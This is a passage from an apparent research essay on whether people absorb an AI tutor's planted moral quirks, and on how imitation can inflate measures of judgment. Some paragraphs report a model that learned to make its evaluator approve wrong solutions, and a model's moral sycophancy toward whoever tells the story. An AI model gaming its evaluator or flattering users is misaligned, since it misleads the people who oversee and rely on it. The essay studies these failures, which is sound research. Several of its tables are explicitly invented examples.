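In the first experiment, with 130 people, those taught to prefer fewer dots chose the die with fewer dots in 94% of their training choices and 97% of their later ones. Those taught the opposite rule learned it about as well, and both groups kept following their rule after the feedback stopped. People who received no feedback chose the die with more dots about two-thirds of the time. Kusev and colleagues suggest that more dots may have looked like more people, or may just have drawn more attention.

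In the second experiment, 240 new participants received the same training, but one die in the test now showed more people than the other. For half the participants in each group, this was the die with fewer dots, and for the other half it was the die with more dots. The table shows how often participants saved the larger number of people.

| Larger group | Learned rule favoured it | No feedback | Learned rule opposed it |
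|---|---|---|---|
| On the die with fewer dots | 96% | 89% | 66% |
| On the die with more dots | 97% | 85% | 67% |

People almost always followed their rule when it agreed with saving more lives, and usually abandoned it when it did not. Kusev and colleagues conclude that the principle of saving the most people overrides a newly learned rule.

Most untrained people saved the larger group, so training increased that choice by only 7 to 12 percentage points when the rule agreed with it, but reduced it by 18 to 23 points when the rule disagreed. In the latter case, people who had learned an arbitrary rule about dots left the larger group to die in a third of their choices, at least twice as often as untrained people.

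Among people whose rule conflicted with saving lives, those who had followed it more closely in training saved the larger group less often (r = −0.63 and −0.71). Kusev and colleagues read these correlations as a sign that people who had learned a rule switched away from it, but a negative correlation suggests that they tended to keep following it.

Because the two rules were opposites and the feedback always followed its rule, the transmission rate is the gap between the two trained groups, 96% minus 66%, or 0.30. In the first experiment, where no lives depended on the choice of die, the rate was about 0.9, based on a rough reconstruction from the reported effect sizes.

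How much of a quirk people absorb depends on whether it conflicts with principles they already hold. A learner comparing two thefts that differ only in time of day can follow her tutor's rule about mornings without violating any other principle. If she has to say whether a white lie at nine in the morning is worse than an assault at six in the evening, she will probably forget the rule. A pretest of plausibility would not detect this difference, because the rule is equally baseless in both cases. The experimenters should therefore test the rule both on matched cases and on cases where it conflicts with such a principle.

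Kusev and colleagues did not preregister these experiments, which show more about behaviour than about belief. Participants may have been working out what the computer would call correct, and nobody asked them whether they thought it right to save the hostages with fewer dots. They also took the test immediately and judged the same story throughout. On the other hand, an AI tutor would give reasons for its rule, and nobody gave these participants any.

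Learning from feedback is often sensible. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2026), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, gave 2,328 people realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one choice and weighing costs and benefits favoured the other. Participants saw the outcome of each decision before facing the next dilemma. Maier and colleagues report that, over 13 choices, participants moved towards whichever approach had produced better consequences. People adapted to this feedback, which contained information about the world, and also to the feedback about dots, which contained none.

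### Copying what is visibly useless

Developmental psychologists have studied a physical version of this tendency. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, showed 12 young chimpanzees and 16 children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a puzzle box. The demonstrator removed a bolt from the top and poked a stick into the hole underneath, where it hit a barrier. She then opened a door at the front and pulled out the reward with the stick. One version of the box was opaque and the other was transparent, so anyone could see that the first step was useless.

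Chimpanzees that began with the opaque box made a median of 59% of their pokes in the useless hole, and this fell to 6% with the transparent box. For children who had the boxes in the same order, the figures were 71% and 80%. Children in a pilot study had told the experimenter that they thought the game was about copying. In the main experiment, she therefore told each child to do whatever seemed necessary and left the room, but the children still copied her.

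Horner and Whiten also included a contrast much like a pair of opposite quirks. Half the children watched the demonstrator push the bolt out, and the rest watched the demonstrator drag it out. The children nearly always used the method they had seen.

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, named this copying overimitation and found that it persisted under time pressure and even after direct warnings. According to Medical Xpress' *Humans appear hardwired to learn by 'over-imitation'* (2007), the researchers first trained children to ignore an adult's unnecessary actions, but the same children then copied the needless steps an adult took to get a toy turtle out of a box.

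McGuigan, Gladstone and Cook (2012) note in *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* that adults copy useless actions more faithfully than preschool children do. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) tested whether adults do this only because they think they are supposed to copy when they are in a laboratory. They put a transparent puzzle box among the games at Edinburgh Zoo, where a researcher posing as a visitor opened it once, using both necessary and useless steps, and walked away.

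Of the 100 people who saw the demonstration, 84 performed at least some of the useless steps, compared with 18 of the 121 who did not see it. By the study's counts, 25 of the 35 adults who saw it removed the pointless bolt. Of the 84 copiers, 78 removed the bolt with the technique they had seen rather than the alternative. Visitors were not assigned to groups entirely at random, because those who reached the box before the demonstration could start went into the comparison group, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

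### Three explanations, applied to an AI tutor

Psychologists disagree about why people overimitate, and each main explanation suggests something different about a tutor that learners know is an AI.

Lyons and colleagues attribute this copying to mistaken causal beliefs. They argue that a child who sees an adult do something on purpose comes to see the action as part of how the object works, which is why warnings don't stop the child from copying it. Whiten and colleagues prefer a looser version, in which people copy everything first and drop the useless parts later. A learner might similarly assume that the time of day matters for some reason she doesn't yet understand. In that case, it should matter little that her tutor is a machine, as long as she thinks it is competent.

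*The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* provides evidence against this explanation, at least for children. The study used familiar objects, which left little room for confusion about causes, yet 62% of the children overimitated at least once. Those who copied an unnecessary action then rated it as more irrational than did those who had not copied it.

Children who copy an action they find silly may be trying to get on with the person who performed it. This affiliation account predicts that learners will absorb less from an AI than from a person, unless they grow fond of the AI, and will show little of the quirk in a private test after the tutor has gone. In line with the account, Venerina's participants often said things they did not believe in order to fit in with a group of people, but hardly ever did so for an AI. The zoo visitors don't fit the account so well,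 because they copied a stranger who had already left. Neither do the children in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, who copied kind and unkind people equally and preferred the kind ones only once they knew of another way to do the task.

The remaining explanation is that people think the useless action is the proper way to do things. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) point out that someone who thinks this will expect everyone else to do it too. In several experiments cited by Whiten and colleagues, preschool children protested when a puppet left out the useless steps. On this account, a learner would absorb an AI's quirk if she took the AI as a guide to how people in general judge. This is a fairly natural assumption about a system trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Telling her that the rule is peculiar to her tutor should then make her less likely to absorb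 it.

A planted-quirk experiment could adapt the puppet test. After the lesson, learners would read the verdict of someone who ignored the time of day and say whether that person had made a mistake. If learners rated wrongs done in the morning more harshly but did not mind others ignoring the hour, the norm explanation would look doubtful. The experimenters could also give everyone the same written explanations, labelled as the work of either an AI or a person, although the labels may change how competent the tutor seems as well as how likeable.

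None of this evidence shows how readily adults absorb a moral quirk. Poking a stick into the wrong hole takes a few seconds and harms nobody, so people have little reason not to copy it.

### Borrowing a chatbot's words

*Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* distinguishes an action's form, or how someone did it, from its outcome. The way a zoo visitor removed the bolt is a matter of form, or style. An AI tutor's explanations also have a form, which includes the words it uses most often, the order in which it raises considerations and how confident it sounds.

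There is good evidence that people pick up at least the words ChatGPT favours. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), since extended with recordings up to April 2026, draws on 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had identified as unscripted. The researchers chose speech because ChatGPT itself may have produced the words in a written text. To find the words it favours, they compared scientific abstracts written by people with versions edited by OpenAI's models, and "delve" ranked first.

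The researchers estimated how often podcasters would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by building a synthetic control, a weighted blend of other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. The use of these words had followed the same course as that of "delve" for six years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology episodes than the blend predicted (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words that the models favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. The researchers also repeated the test using 28 earlier dates as the release date and found no such rise.

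*The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found a similar increase in words such as "significant" in machine-learning papers and conference talks. Speakers often prepare talks from their papers, so the podcasts are better evidence of what people say unprompted.

A time trend like this can show that speech changed when ChatGPT arrived and moved towards its preferences, but not who changed or how. The data do not identify which podcasters used ChatGPT, and some may have learned "delve" from colleagues, guests, or articles that ChatGPT had helped to write. The synthetic control also assumes that nothing else made these words more common at the same time, and that ChatGPT did not affect how often people used the comparison words.

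Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell. In business podcasts, it dropped to 30% below the level predicted from the blend. By then, newer OpenAI models used the word less, and the press had made it notorious as a sign of AI writing. Less exposure might explain a return to the old level, but a fall below it looks more like deliberate avoidance. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed high. If the same happens with moral quirks, learners who notice one may overcorrect.

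Yakura and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment with 496 people, which avoids most of the problems with trends. In each of 12 rounds of a game, a chatbot described one of six pictures and the participant had to pick it out. The chatbot always said "mug" to some people and "cup" to others, with similar pairs for verbs and adjectives. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, everyone described new pictures aloud without the chatbot.

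Participants used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Treating the pairs as opposite quirks gives a transmission rate of about 0.36. When participants later had to choose which of two words they preferred for a picture, 63% of their choices matched the chatbot's, for a rate of 0.26. Only 15 people noticed anything about the chatbot's word choice.

The higher figure probably overstates absorption. Participants were describing the new pictures for a future player of the same game, so they had good reason to reuse words that had already worked. The lower figure is less open to this objection. Both figures come from a single session, which is weak evidence of the durable change the researchers discuss, and they acknowledge that it captures only an early signal.

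The participants who tried to predict a 1930 model's verdicts also picked up some of its style, but they were trying to sound like it. No published experiment seems to have randomly varied an AI's style of moral reasoning and then examined how people reason on their own.

### Scoring a tutor's style

Such an experiment would need two tutors that reach the same verdicts for the same reasons but express them differently. For example, tutor A might say "then again" where tutor B says "on the other hand". Tutor A would usually discuss the victim first and hedge often, while tutor B would usually discuss the wrongdoer first and sound confident. After the tutoring, learners would explain their own verdicts on new cases.

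Each feature gets its own transmission rate. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Feature | What the researchers count | Tutors A and B | Learners of A and B | Transmission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted phrase | "Then again" as a share of uses of either phrase | 100% and 0% | 60% and 40% | 0.20 |
| Order | Share of answers that discuss the victim first | 90% and 10% | 58% and 50% | 0.10 |
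| Hedging | Words such as "perhaps" and "might", per 100 words | 5 and 1 | 3.1 and 2.5 | 0.15 |

A computer can count the phrases and most of the hedges. People who don't know which tutor a learner had should code the order, since a learner may mention the victim in passing and get to the injury only later. Learners should give their explanations aloud, as in the picture game, so they can't paste in text from another chatbot.

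Hedging is the hardest to interpret because a learner may write "perhaps" only because she finds the case difficult. The experimenters could reduce this problem by telling learners which side to argue. If everyone has to defend the man who read his colleague's messages, differences in hedging are less likely to come from differences in verdict.

### Sounding like the tutor without agreeing with it

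A learner could borrow her tutor's phrases and caution while judging every case as she would have before, just as someone who starts saying "mug" has not changed her mind about anything. The borrowed style might still raise blind ratings of her reasons. She could also absorb the rule about mornings and explain it entirely in her own words, so a search of her essays for chatbot phrases would find nothing.

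The puzzle boxes offer a small precedent. Six of the zoo visitors who copied the useless removal of the bolt used the other technique, so they copied the researcher's action but not her method. Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees mostly dropped the useless pokes when they could see inside the box, but with both boxes they tended to open the front door by the method they had seen.

To measure style and verdict separately, experimenters can swap the morning and evening rules within each style, as they would for the warm and brusque tutors. Comparing the hedging tutor's learners with the confident tutor's shows the uptake of style, and comparing the morning groups with the evening groups shows the uptake of the quirk. Rates of 0.15 for hedging and close to zero for the quirk would mean that learners had picked up their tutors' style but not their quirk. The design would also show whether a hedging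 tutor passes on its quirk less readily than a confident one.

A tutor's style can also affect its learners' verdicts. A tutor that always starts with the victim's injuries may make its learners harsher, even if it never recommends a harsher verdict. The experimenters should therefore also compare the average severity of the two style groups, and choose planted phrases that don't imply a judgment. "Then again" is safe, but a tutor that says "betrayed" where another says "let down" also teaches a view of the case.

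## How far imitation alone can raise each measure

The quirk-only tutor teaches only the morning or evening rule, so experimenters can use it to test the measures themselves. If its learners score higher than untutored learners on a ground-truth-free measure, the difference is the imitation gain. The experimenters calculate this gain for every measure and compare it with the gain of the ordinary tutor's learners.

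In a hypothetical example, learners judge 20 new cases twice, a few days apart. Untutored learners give the same verdict both times in 70% of cases, the ordinary tutor's learners in 80%, and the quirk-only tutor's learners in 78%.

$$\frac{\text{imitation gain}}{\text{ordinary gain}} = \frac{0.78 - 0.70}{0.80 - 0.70} = 0.8$$

Imitation could therefore have produced 80% of the ordinary tutor's gain, but this doesn't show that it did. The ordinary tutor's learners may have become steadier because they now understand promises better, and the others because they look at the clock. But the rise from 0.70 to 0.80 is poor evidence of better judgment on its own, since a lesson with nothing worth learning produced almost as large a rise.

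The 80% estimate is also imprecise, because it is a ratio of two small differences. With 390 learners in each group and a standard deviation of 0.15 in their scores, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 99%.

A small imitation gain is reassuring only if the quirk-only learners absorbed the quirk. If their transmission rate is close to zero, they imitated the tutor too little for the audit to show whether imitation can raise the measure.

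### Any rule will do

A person who imitated her AI tutor perfectly, and learned nothing else, would judge every new case exactly as the tutor would. On any measure that depends only on her verdicts, she would get the same score as the tutor. Experimenters can therefore find out what score perfect imitation would produce by giving the tutor the test before they recruit anyone.

Real chatbots would not score perfectly on consistency. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) put the same scenarios to four models repeatedly and found that they differed substantially in how often they repeated their own judgments. A learner can be more consistent than such a tutor, because she may pick up its rule without its lapses. From here on, "the perfect imitator" means a learner who always follows the tutor's rule.

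Research on language models offers a proof that a rule need not be a good one to pass a consistency test. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, examined a method for finding out what a model knows without an answer key. The method trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. For each question, the probe gives one probability to the answer "yes", $p^+$, and another to "no", $p^-$. Training minimises

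$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to one, and the second penalises uncertainty. For any feature *h* that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of words, setting $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ makes both terms zero. A probe that only counts words can therefore get a perfect score.

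The proof shows that useless rules can score perfectly, but it doesn't show that training will find them. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews, then used several methods of this kind to sort the reviews into positive and negative. Accuracy fell to chance (50%), and many of the probes sorted the reviews by the planted word instead.

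The more noticeable a planted feature is, the more it seems to matter. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) planted features in solutions to maths problems. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one solution, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues could detect these losses only because they had an answer key, and they warn that such failures may go unnoticed without one.

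Only the algebra applies directly to people, because people are not probes. But a morning rule behaves like *h* in that anyone who follows it strictly never contradicts herself.

### What imitation does to each measure

The table shows what would happen to the eight measures if learners absorbed a quirk and nothing else.

| Measure | Perfect imitator | Partial imitation | Does it separate learners of opposed tutors? |
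|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with oneself | Perfect | Rises | No |
| Stability under order and wording | Perfect, unless rewording hides the hour | Rises | No |
| CWS ratio | No upper limit | Rises, sometimes enormously | No |
| Agreement among learners | Perfect among one tutor's learners | Rises within a group, falls between opposed groups | Yes |
| Match with a later considered verdict | Perfect if the quirk survives reflection | Could rise or fall | No |
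| Resistance to counterargument | Perfect if she never gives way | Could rise or fall | No, if each hears a challenge to her own rule |
| Blind ratings of reasons | Same as the tutor's | Probably rises if the tutor explains things well | No, if the rules sound equally plausible |
| Self-reported insight | Her verdicts don't determine it | Probably rises | No |

Agreement with oneself rises because a rule settles cases that a learner would otherwise have wavered over. Suppose the rule settles a share *s* of the cases and she treats the others as she did before, agreeing with herself 70% of the time. Her new score is

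$$s + 0.70\,(1 - s)$$

An *s* of about 0.27 is enough to reach 0.78. A learner who decided roughly one case in four based on the hour, and learned nothing else, would match the quirk-only group in the example.

Stability under reordering should rise for the same reason. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, altering a scenario was more likely to flip a model's verdict if the model had judged that scenario inconsistently, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.49 across models. If people are similar, a rule that removes a learner's doubts will also make her less sensitive to wording, even when she ought to have doubts.

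Agreement among learners is the one measure in the table that can expose opposed quirks, provided the experimenters compare learners across tutors. Suppose 60% of untutored learners call a certain morning theft seriously wrong. Two of them chosen at random will agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If 90% of tutor A's learners and 30% of tutor B's call it seriously wrong, the probabilities are:

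- two learners of tutor A: 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82
- two learners of tutor B: 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58
- one learner of each: 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34

People within each group agree with one another more than untutored people do, but the two groups agree much less with each other. An experimenter who used only one tutor would see the rise in agreement but miss the disagreement between groups.

More elaborate measures of agreement have the same weakness. *Assessing rater performance without a 'gold standard' using consensus theory* describes a method, illustrated with readings of elbow X-rays, that estimates each rater's competence from everyone's answers and gives competent raters more weight. If the raters were all learners of a single tutor, the method would probably rate the best imitators as the most competent.

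Agreement is still useful when most people are right to begin with. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, cite research in which rewarding a model for majority answers could replace rewarding it for correct ones, and a study in which prolonged training on such signals made performance collapse. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) shows how this can happen by proving that a model rewarded for giving its own most common answer ends up giving that answer every time, even when it is wrong.

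The match between quick and considered verdicts is more promising, because thinking may expose a baseless rule. In a constructed example, a learner's snap verdicts match her considered ones in 15 of 20 cases before tutoring. The tutor's quirk then changes four of the matching snap verdicts. If she rejects the rule after a month of thought, those four no longer match and her score falls to 11. If she applies the rule in her considered verdicts too, her score stays at 15 or rises. A fall would therefore suggest that the lesson had left a habit she does not endorse on reflection, but a rise could mean either that she had learned something or that the quirk had also shaped her considered judgment.

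Resistance to counterargument is similarly ambiguous. An imitator who has memorised her tutor's replies may hold out against every challenge, while another may give up as soon as somebody asks why the hour should matter. A good judge should resist bad arguments and yield to good ones, but experimenters usually can't tell which are which because they have no agreed set of correct moral answers. With the planted quirk, they know that an argument against the morning rule is a good one, so a learner who resists it has made a mistake.

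Blind ratings depend on how well the tutor explains itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes an extreme case of ratings going wrong. Researchers trained a model on an evaluator's opinion of its solutions. Accuracy improved at first, then dropped sharply while the ratings kept rising, because the model had found ways to make the evaluator approve wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator correct answers for 1% of the problems prevented the collapse.

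A learner with one 40-minute lesson has no chance to practise on her raters like this. Her tutor may have had plenty of practice, since developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings. Canavan and colleagues cite evidence that this training can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. A learner who copies her tutor's phrasing also picks up some of its persuasiveness.

Raters could also check whether a learner's reasons support her verdict. Rahman and colleagues found that models that had memorised their training problems tended to give correct answers with reasoning that did not justify them. But this check would catch only a careless imitator, because "It was worse because he did it in the morning" does support a harsher verdict if one accepts the rule.

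No similar derivation works for insight, because two people can reach identical verdicts and feel differently about them. A quirk-only learner has at least heard a reason that was new to her, which may feel like insight whether or not the reason is good.

### The CWS ratio, worked through

Imitation alone can raise the CWS ratio the most, because a quirk affects both its numerator and its denominator. Suppose a learner rates each of two vignettes twice, and the vignettes differ only in the time of day.

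| Constructed ratings | Morning version | Evening version | Variation between cases | Variation between repeats | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 5, 7 | 6, 8 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| After absorbing the quirk | 7, 8 | 4, 5 | 9 | 0.5 | 18 |

Before the lesson, her averages for the two cases are 6 and 7. She rates each case twice, so by the formula given earlier, the variation between cases is 2 × (0.5² + 0.5²) = 1. Each rating is one point from its case's average, so the variation between repeats is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/2 = 2. After the lesson, the averages are 7.5 and 4.5, so the variation between cases is 2 × (1.5² + 1.5²) = 9. Each rating is now half a point from its case's average, so the variation between repeats is (4 × 0.5²)/2 = 0.5.

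Her ratio has risen 36-fold, although she has learned nothing worthwhile. The two versions describe the same wrong, so a good judge would rate them alike and have a numerator close to zero. A perfect imitator who repeated her ratings exactly would have a denominator of zero and an infinite ratio.

The inventors of the ratio acknowledged that someone who consistently responds to an irrelevant feature can get a misleadingly high score. An experimenter might reply that nobody would use such an odd pair of vignettes to measure expertise, and on a more varied test the effect is indeed much smaller. If half of *k* cases take place in the morning, each case gets *r* ratings, and the hour is unrelated to how serious the wrong is, a quirk that opens a gap of *g* points adds

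$$\frac{rk}{k-1} \cdot \frac{g^2}{4}$$

to the top of the ratio. Take 20 wrongs, from white lies to assaults, with two ratings each. If the averages for the cases have a variance of 4 and the repeats have a variance of 1, the ratio starts at 2 × 4/1 = 8. A gap of 0.4 points raises it to only about 8.1, and even the tutor's full 2-point gap raises it to about 10.1.

Consistency matters more on a test like this, because halving the variation between repeats raises the ratio from 8 to 16, whatever the learner bases her ratings on. The experimenters should therefore report the ratio's numerator and denominator separately.

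Consistent ratings alone are not a good sign of expertise. Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather-related flying scenarios. The pilots distinguished best between scenarios, but the geography students were the most consistent, and the three groups' ratios of discrimination to inconsistency did not differ significantly. In a second study, the researchers added a task designed to stop people relying on their memory of earlier ratings. Moral tutoring experiments need a similar task, because learners can remember a rating more easily when they can reconstruct it from a simple rule.

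Consistency still has some value. In personnel selection, formulas that weight assessments of candidates at random, but apply the same weights to every candidate, have outperformed expert judges. But those formulas use information relevant to the job, and the hour of a theft has no comparable bearing on how wrong it was.

### A model that became steadier without judging better

*Consistency Is Not Validity* provides the clearest experimental example of the two diverging. It reports an attempt by Google DeepMind researchers to improve a language model's moral judgment by rewarding good arguments, on the theory that arguing well leads to better judgment.

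The researchers extracted 185 dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. A logic program checked whether each dilemma, as they had encoded it, involved two duties that nobody could fulfil together, and 156 passed. A small version of Google's Gemma 4 then argued each dilemma from five ethical frameworks in turn, such as utilitarianism or care ethics. Each time, it wrote eight answers, compared every pair in both orders, and received a reward based on those comparisons, without being told which verdicts were correct.

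The model judged arguments reasonably well. On pairs of arguments written by people, it chose the one that human raters had scored higher in 78.5% of the comparisons it could settle, and in 93.3% when the human preference was strongest.

The researchers then tested the trained model on dilemmas, advice posts and fables it had not seen in training. As a shortcut, they also tried skipping the training and putting four randomly chosen examples of similar cases in the model's prompt.

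| Test | Before training | After training | Untrained, with four random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options change order, ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| The same, clear dilemmas | 1.2% | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% | 48.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 81.4% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | No comparable figure |

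Training more than halved the model's flips when ambiguous dilemmas were reordered, making it a much better judge by that measure. But moral sycophancy, here meaning siding with whoever tells the story when each party tells it in turn, hardly changed. Accuracy on the fables fell by 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.8).

The model also began to sound more like a judge, using "must" and "should" more and "because" less. The share of indirect replies to the advice posts fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to reach them, and that the easiest premise to use is whatever the user supplied.

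The trained model was steadier in some ways, but it became less consistent when comparing pairs of human arguments. Its preference changed with the order of the arguments in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

The four random examples cut flips on ambiguous dilemmas more than training did, though they made clear cases less stable. Some of the drop in flips may have come from refusing to decide. With the examples in its prompt, the model called 103 of 587 clear dilemmas irresolvable, compared with five without them. A model that gives this answer in both orders avoids a flip without choosing a side.

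The evidence that training did not improve judgment is weaker than the evidence that it made verdicts more consistent. Each fable has a single reference moral, and a reader might reasonably prefer another. The researchers also trained only one size of model, once per set-up. But verdicts also became more consistent without better judgment in two variants, one with invented dilemmas and one in which training also shaped the model's private reasoning, so the pattern is probably not a fluke of one run.

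*MORABLES* (2025), which introduced the fables, includes a test that shows how a judge can be consistently wrong. The right answer to some questions was "none of the others", which models were very reluctant to choose. When a model picked a wrong moral instead, the researchers checked whether it had also called that moral true when asked about it separately. They took frequent agreement between the two answers to mean that the model had a stable but flawed reading of the fable.

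### From models to people

The result on reordering is relevant to people because the measure is the same for both. If tutoring halves learners' flips, an experimenter needs further evidence before counting that as improvement.

The sizes of the effects do not carry over to people. A small language model may change its verdict when the options are reordered because it is biased towards whichever comes first, and any prompt that weakens this bias will make it look more consistent. Order effects in people may have other causes. Adults also come to a lesson with long-held moral opinions, so a few examples will probably sway them less than they would sway a model with nothing else in its prompt.

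The model also did not imitate a tutor. It became steadier by being rewarded for its own arguments, and the random examples contained no planted moral rule. The experiment therefore provides no estimate of an imitation gain, in models or in people. Researchers could estimate the gain for models fairly easily by replacing the random examples with four that apply the morning rule.

### Narrowing down what imitation contributed

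The audit compares group averages, so it cannot show how the ordinary tutor's learners made their gain. Tutors A and B teach everything the ordinary tutor does, plus a quirk, which allows some finer tests.

One way to test whether the gains come from imitation is to correlate each learner's quirk score with her gain, after reversing the sign of the scores for tutor B's learners so that a higher score always means more absorption. If they do, the learners who absorbed more of the quirk should have gained more.

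Attentive learners may both absorb more of the quirk and gain more in consistency. Suppose half the learners in an experiment paid close attention, absorbed 0.6 points of the quirk and gained 0.15 in consistency, while the rest paid little attention, absorbed 0.2 and gained 0.05. The averages would be 0.4 and 0.10, and absorption would have a strong positive correlation with gain even if the quirk contributed nothing to anyone's gain. Asking learners what they remember of the lesson and adjusting for their answers would help, but only to the extent that memory reflects attention.

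A weak correlation isn't conclusive either, because noise in both scores hides a real relationship. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the two scores have reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, the experimenters should expect to observe only

$$0.5 \times \sqrt{0.4 \times 0.5} \approx 0.22$$

Randomly varying the strength of the quirk would be better. Some learners would get a tutor that rates morning wrongs half a point higher, and others would get one that rates them 1 or 2 points higher. Attentive learners would then be equally common in every group, so a gain that grew with the strength of the quirk would have to come from the quirk. The opposite result would be harder to interpret, since learners may notice a strong quirk and reject it.

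Experimenters can also score only the cases that give no hint of the hour, since the quirk doesn't apply to them. Suppose the quirk-only learners gain 0.08 in consistency on cases with a stated time but only 0.01 on cases without one, while tutor A's learners gain 0.10 on both. Following the morning rule cannot explain the 0.10 gain on cases without a stated time.

However, tutor A also gives opinions that bear on those cases, such as its views on lying, loyalty and theft, and its learners may have copied these just as uncritically. The restriction therefore removes only imitation of the quirk. A quirk may also spread to cases it does not strictly cover. For example, a learner who has come to judge wrongs done in the morning more harshly may picture the morning when a story doesn't mention the time. The small gain of 0.01 among quirk-only learners would give some idea of how much this spread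 matters.

A stricter approach is to count only the gains that learners of opposed tutors share. This works badly for measures such as self-agreement, because both groups can become equally consistent for different reasons, tutor A's learners by following the morning rule and tutor B's by following the evening rule.

The experimenters should look instead for changes of verdict that both groups share. If both groups judge a doctor who gossips about a patient more harshly than untutored learners do, whatever the hour, then neither rule about the hour can be responsible. Higher agreement between the two groups would also suggest something other than imitation of the quirks, since imitation would lower agreement, as in the theft example, where it fell from 0.52 to 0.34.

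But two tutors built from the same language model share nearly all of its views, so their learners may have copied the same mistake. Using models from different companies would help only where those models disagree. Canavan and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they pooled the predictions of many probes, hoping that some would track the truth. Pooling helped with some planted features but did not reliably solve the problem.

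Counting only shared gains can also discard real learning. Nothing valuable is lost when the morning and evening rules cancel out. But when one tutor argues for rules and the other for outcomes, as in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, each may teach something valuable that the other leaves out, and this method would count neither lesson.

### When the quirk reaches every test case

If every test case mentions the time of day, the audit can overstate how much imitation helps a real tutor's learners. The quirk-only learner then always has a rule to apply, but an ordinary tutor's learner may not. She may remember the tutor's verdict on reading a colleague's messages and still be unable to predict its verdict on selling a dead relative's letters. She can't imitate a verdict she can't predict, so she must judge the case for herself.

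The earlier formula shows how much this matters. Split *s*, the share of cases that the rule settles, into coverage, the share of test cases to which the rule applies, and uptake, the share of those in which the learner lets it decide. The rule can add at most 0.30 to a score that starts at 0.70, so

$$\text{imitation gain} = 0.30 \times \text{coverage} \times \text{uptake}$$

In the constructed experiment, coverage is 100% and uptake is about 27%, which gives the gain of 0.08. In the table, uptake stays the same and coverage varies.

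| Coverage | Imitation gain | Share of the ordinary gain of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.08 | 80% |
| 50% | 0.04 | 40% |
| 25% | 0.02 | 20% |

If what learners remember of the ordinary tutor's views applies to only a quarter of the new cases, the audit's estimate of the possible role of imitation is four times too high. The hour is also unusually easy to apply, because a learner only has to notice it, whereas a view about loyalty needs interpretation and is easier to apply inconsistently.

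Other differences have the opposite effect. A real tutor's views usually have better reasons behind them than the morning rule, so learners may base their judgments on them more often. Some are also very broad, so a learner who has noticed that her tutor nearly always sides with the injured party can apply that to almost any case.

The experimenters can deal with part of this by varying the coverage. They could give separate groups of quirk-only learners tests in which all, half or a quarter of the cases mention the time, and check whether the imitation gain shrinks in proportion. They would then need to estimate the ordinary tutor's coverage. They could show its lesson transcripts to people outside the experiment, pay them to predict its verdicts on the test cases, and compare their accuracy with that of people who had not seen the transcripts. Where the transcripts don't help, a learner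 has little to imitate. This estimate would probably be too high, because someone reading a transcript can work out more of a tutor's views than a learner will remember two weeks later.

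## Whether planted quirks stand in for an AI's own biases

The practical worry is about views that an AI tutor has without anyone planting them. For example, a tutor might give loyalty too little weight, and so be lenient towards a woman who reports her brother for a trivial offence and a man who drops an old friend after a scandal. People are unlikely to meet a tutor with a rule about mornings outside an experiment, and measuring how much of that rule learners absorb doesn't directly show how much of the view about loyalty they would absorb.

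### Which way the estimate errs

The view about loyalty is respectable, so a learner has less reason to reject it than the rule about mornings. A test that uses an odd quirk will therefore probably underestimate how much of a plausible bias people absorb.

Tutors can also defend their own biases better than planted quirks. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which chatbots changed people's minds by giving them a lot of factual claims, evidence and reasoning. A tutor has plenty of such material to support a bias about loyalty, but almost none to support a quirk about mornings.

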